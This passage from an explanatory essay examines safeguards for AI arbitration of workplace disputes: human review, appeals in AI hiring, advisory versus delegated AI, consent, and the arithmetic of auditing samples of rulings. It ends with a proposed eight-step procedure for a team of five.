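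People chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in their answers, but slightly less accurate. They missed the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for unchanged estimates.

The reviewers changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw, but they didn't focus on the estimates that most needed correcting. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust, they moved the estimates with the largest errors by less (9.6 points against 11.3).

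This isn't very surprising, because the model made its largest errors on pupils whose profiles were misleading, and the reviewers saw only the same profiles. A reviewer who reads the same chat log as the arbiter is in much the same position. Someone who can question Ines and Karl, or who heard their conversation in the corridor, has a better chance of finding a serious error. The experiment shows that a team's comfort with a reviewed system is poor evidence that the review works. Its participants had no expertise and got no feedback, and the loss of accuracy was small, so it doesn't show that review is generally harmful.

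### The right to appeal

An appeal differs from routine review because the person who lost can start it. If appeals are valuable because they correct mistakes, they should be more valuable when the system makes more mistakes. Suppose appeals succeed for half of the qualified applicants a hiring system wrongly rejects. Out of 100 qualified applicants, five would win an appeal if the system wrongly rejects 10, and 15 would win if it wrongly rejects 30.

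Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people value appeals in this way. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. They randomly varied six features of the systems to estimate how much each one raised the chance that people chose a system.

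| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those the AI lets through, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
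| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent auditors check for bias | 6.8 |

The value of an appeal did not rise with the error rate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points across the range of error rates would be negligible. The changes for appeals and for the option to ask for a human fell within a stricter limit of 3 points, and the change for the audit fell within the 5-point limit. Having a human involved did not become more valuable either, as it was worth 28.5 points at a 10% error rate and 23.9 at 30%.

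Applicants also preferred, by 3 points, a human who received suggestions from the AI to one who saw only the candidates it had let through. Only the human who received suggestions could overturn a rejection by the AI, but this preference did not grow with the error rate.

One explanation is that people value an appeal as a sign of respect, whether or not it changes anything. This fits the older finding that people rate a procedure as fairer when they can comment, even if it is too late to affect the result. But the job seekers may also have doubted that an appeal would work at a company whose system was often wrong, or taken the offer of an appeal as a hint that the system was better than stated. The descriptions did not say how well appeals worked, and the choices were hypothetical. Wang and colleagues can therefore rule out only a simple version of the idea that people value appeals because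 they correct errors.

If, as this result suggests, people value an appeal process regardless of how many errors it could correct, an employer could win acceptance with one that corrects none. How often appeals succeed, and whether the successful ones were right, would be better evidence that the process works than how much people like having it.

Appeals can help find errors because losers are more likely to contest a wrong ruling than a right one. Suppose an arbiter gets 80 disputes right out of 100, and losers appeal against half of the 20 wrong rulings and a fifth of the 80 right ones. That makes 26 appeals, ten of them justified. A reviewer who decides 70% of appeals correctly would fix seven wrong rulings and overturn about five right ones. So appeals can help even when the reviewer is less accurate than the arbiter, though in this example the reviewer has to be right more than about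 62% of the time. If junior staff are afraid to appeal, fewer errors will be fixed, and those that remain will fall mostly on them.

The reviewer should decide before seeing the arbiter's ruling, because participants in Agudo and colleagues' study were much less accurate after seeing a wrong one. This is hard when the appeal itself reveals who lost, so a team could ask both parties to restate their cases without mentioning the result.

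The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain fully automated decisions and, where it allows them, gives people rights to human intervention and to contest the result. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools require a bias audit and a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, employers don't have to provide that alternative. Courts can annul formal arbitration awards, but this is far too expensive for an ordinary quarrel at work.

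### Limiting what the arbiter may do

A team can also limit the harm from an arbiter's mistakes by making its verdicts advisory. Ines and Karl could then reject a bad ruling without having to overturn it, though they could also reject a good one.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in a bargaining game. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. In one game an AI could advise players on each move, in another it could comment on moves they had drafted, and in a third it could move on their behalf. All three versions used the same language model, and players could always ignore it.

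When asked which kind of help they would want again, 44% of participants chose the adviser and only 19% chose the delegate that moved for them. But groups seemed to gain only when the delegate was available. That gain was significant on its own (*p* = 0.033) but not after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10). Advice made almost no difference to the groups' results, although trades based on it created more value than trades people devised themselves. Zhu and colleagues think people reduced the benefit of the AI's help by changing or ignoring its suggestions.

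The evidence that keeping the final say has a downside is therefore suggestive. It also comes from a game in which each player had their own AI and the chips had a known value. In a dispute over weekends, nobody can score the outcome afterwards, and a party who rejects a proposal may have a good reason that the arbiter doesn't know. A team has more reason to keep the final say when it can't measure how well the arbiter does.

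A team could also narrow the arbiter's scope. It might let the AI rule on whether a swap followed the written rule, which can be checked against a record, but not on whether parents should get first choice of weekends, which depends on values. Jain and colleagues' results support a version of this, since the AI added most where it was reliable and people did better on the cases where it was unsure. The results don't show that a team can divide cases by topic.

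Another safeguard is to let people withdraw their consent to AI arbitration, but when they can do so matters. If either party can withdraw after seeing the ruling, the ruling is only advice. Banning withdrawal entirely could leave a team stuck with an arbiter that turns out to be biased. One compromise is to let either party choose a human decider at any time before the ruling, and to let the whole team vote at fixed intervals on whether to keep the arbiter. The vote should be private, so that opposing the employer's chosen system carries less risk.

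Continued use is not good evidence of consent. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 7.8% of job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still said they would apply to employers that used it. Current employees have even less freedom to leave.

### Auditing a sample of rulings

An audit can find errors that nobody contested. A reviewer decides a random sample of past disputes again from the same record, without seeing the arbiter's verdicts, and then compares the two sets of decisions.

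An audit that decides a sample of verdicts again is more likely to catch errors if the sample is larger. If a share *w* of verdicts is wrong and the audit covers *n* verdicts, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ. With 5% of verdicts wrong and 20 audited, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so more than a third of such audits would contain no errors to find. Even if all 20 are found correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

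If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the audit would need 59 disputes to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A team with two disputes a month would take about two and a half years to produce that many, and the supplier might replace the model before then. An arbiter that got 20% of verdicts wrong would be much easier to detect, because 14 disputes would be enough.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose one of the 20 verdicts is wrong and the auditor decides 90% of disputes correctly. On average, the auditor would disagree with the arbiter about 2.8 times, but only 0.9 of those disagreements would come from arbiter errors. A disagreement is a reason to look at the case again, and a team that counted every disagreement as an arbiter error would think its arbiter much worse than it is.

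Small teams can make up for having few rulings to audit in several ways. Twelve teams with two disputes a month each could pool their rulings and sample from 24 a month, if they use the same model and instructions. A team could also test the arbiter on old disputes before installing it, or concentrate the audit on disputes where errors are likely. If all the errors are in the closest third of disputes, an overall error rate of 5% means that 15% of the rulings in that third are wrong, and an audit of 20 of them would have a 96% chance of including an error. A targeted audit is better for finding mistakes, but its error rate can't be used as an estimate for all rulings.

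### A procedure for a team of five

In a team of five, a dispute between two members leaves three others who can judge it. The steps below combine the safeguards, but no experiment has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Vote privately on which disputes the arbiter may handle, and set a date to vote again. | Only reasonable |
| 2. Let both parties correct the record and give the arbiter their statements together. Until it rules, either party may choose a human instead. | Only reasonable as a way to reduce errors, though job seekers value the option of a human |
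| 3. Run the dispute several times, with the parties in both orders. If the winner changes, settle it without the arbiter. | Some evidence: sorting cases by the AI's consistency raised accuracy in fact-checking |
| 4. Before anyone sees the verdict, have the three other members each write down a decision. | Evidence that this improves private judgements when the AI is wrong, but not that it improves final ones |
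| 5. Show the messages and the rule the arbiter relied on, then the verdict. | Some evidence for showing sources, though the benefit faded with practice |
| 6. If the verdict matches the majority of the written decisions, let it stand. If not, ask someone outside the team to decide without seeing either. | Only reasonable: Agudo and colleagues proposed a third party but did not test one |
| 7. Allow one appeal to an outsider if a party has new information. | Evidence that people value appeals, but not that appeals correct errors |
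| 8. Pool rulings with other teams and decide a sample again each quarter. | Only reasonable: the arithmetic supports it, but no experiment does |

Step 6 would probably improve accuracy the most. Suppose the arbiter is right in 80% of disputes, each colleague and the outsider are right in 70%, and all their mistakes are independent. A majority of the three colleagues would be right in 78% of disputes. They would agree with the arbiter in 67% of disputes and be right in 94% of those. If the outsider settled the rest, the team would be right in about 86% of all disputes, compared with 80% if it always followed the arbiter.

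If the outsider did no better than a coin toss, the figure would fall to 79%, and the team would do slightly better by following the arbiter. The gain would also shrink if the three colleagues, the outsider and the arbiter made the same mistakes, as they might if they all relied on the same incomplete chat log. Three colleagues would have to read the record of every dispute, which may be worth their time for a contested bonus but probably not for a disagreement over one Saturday.
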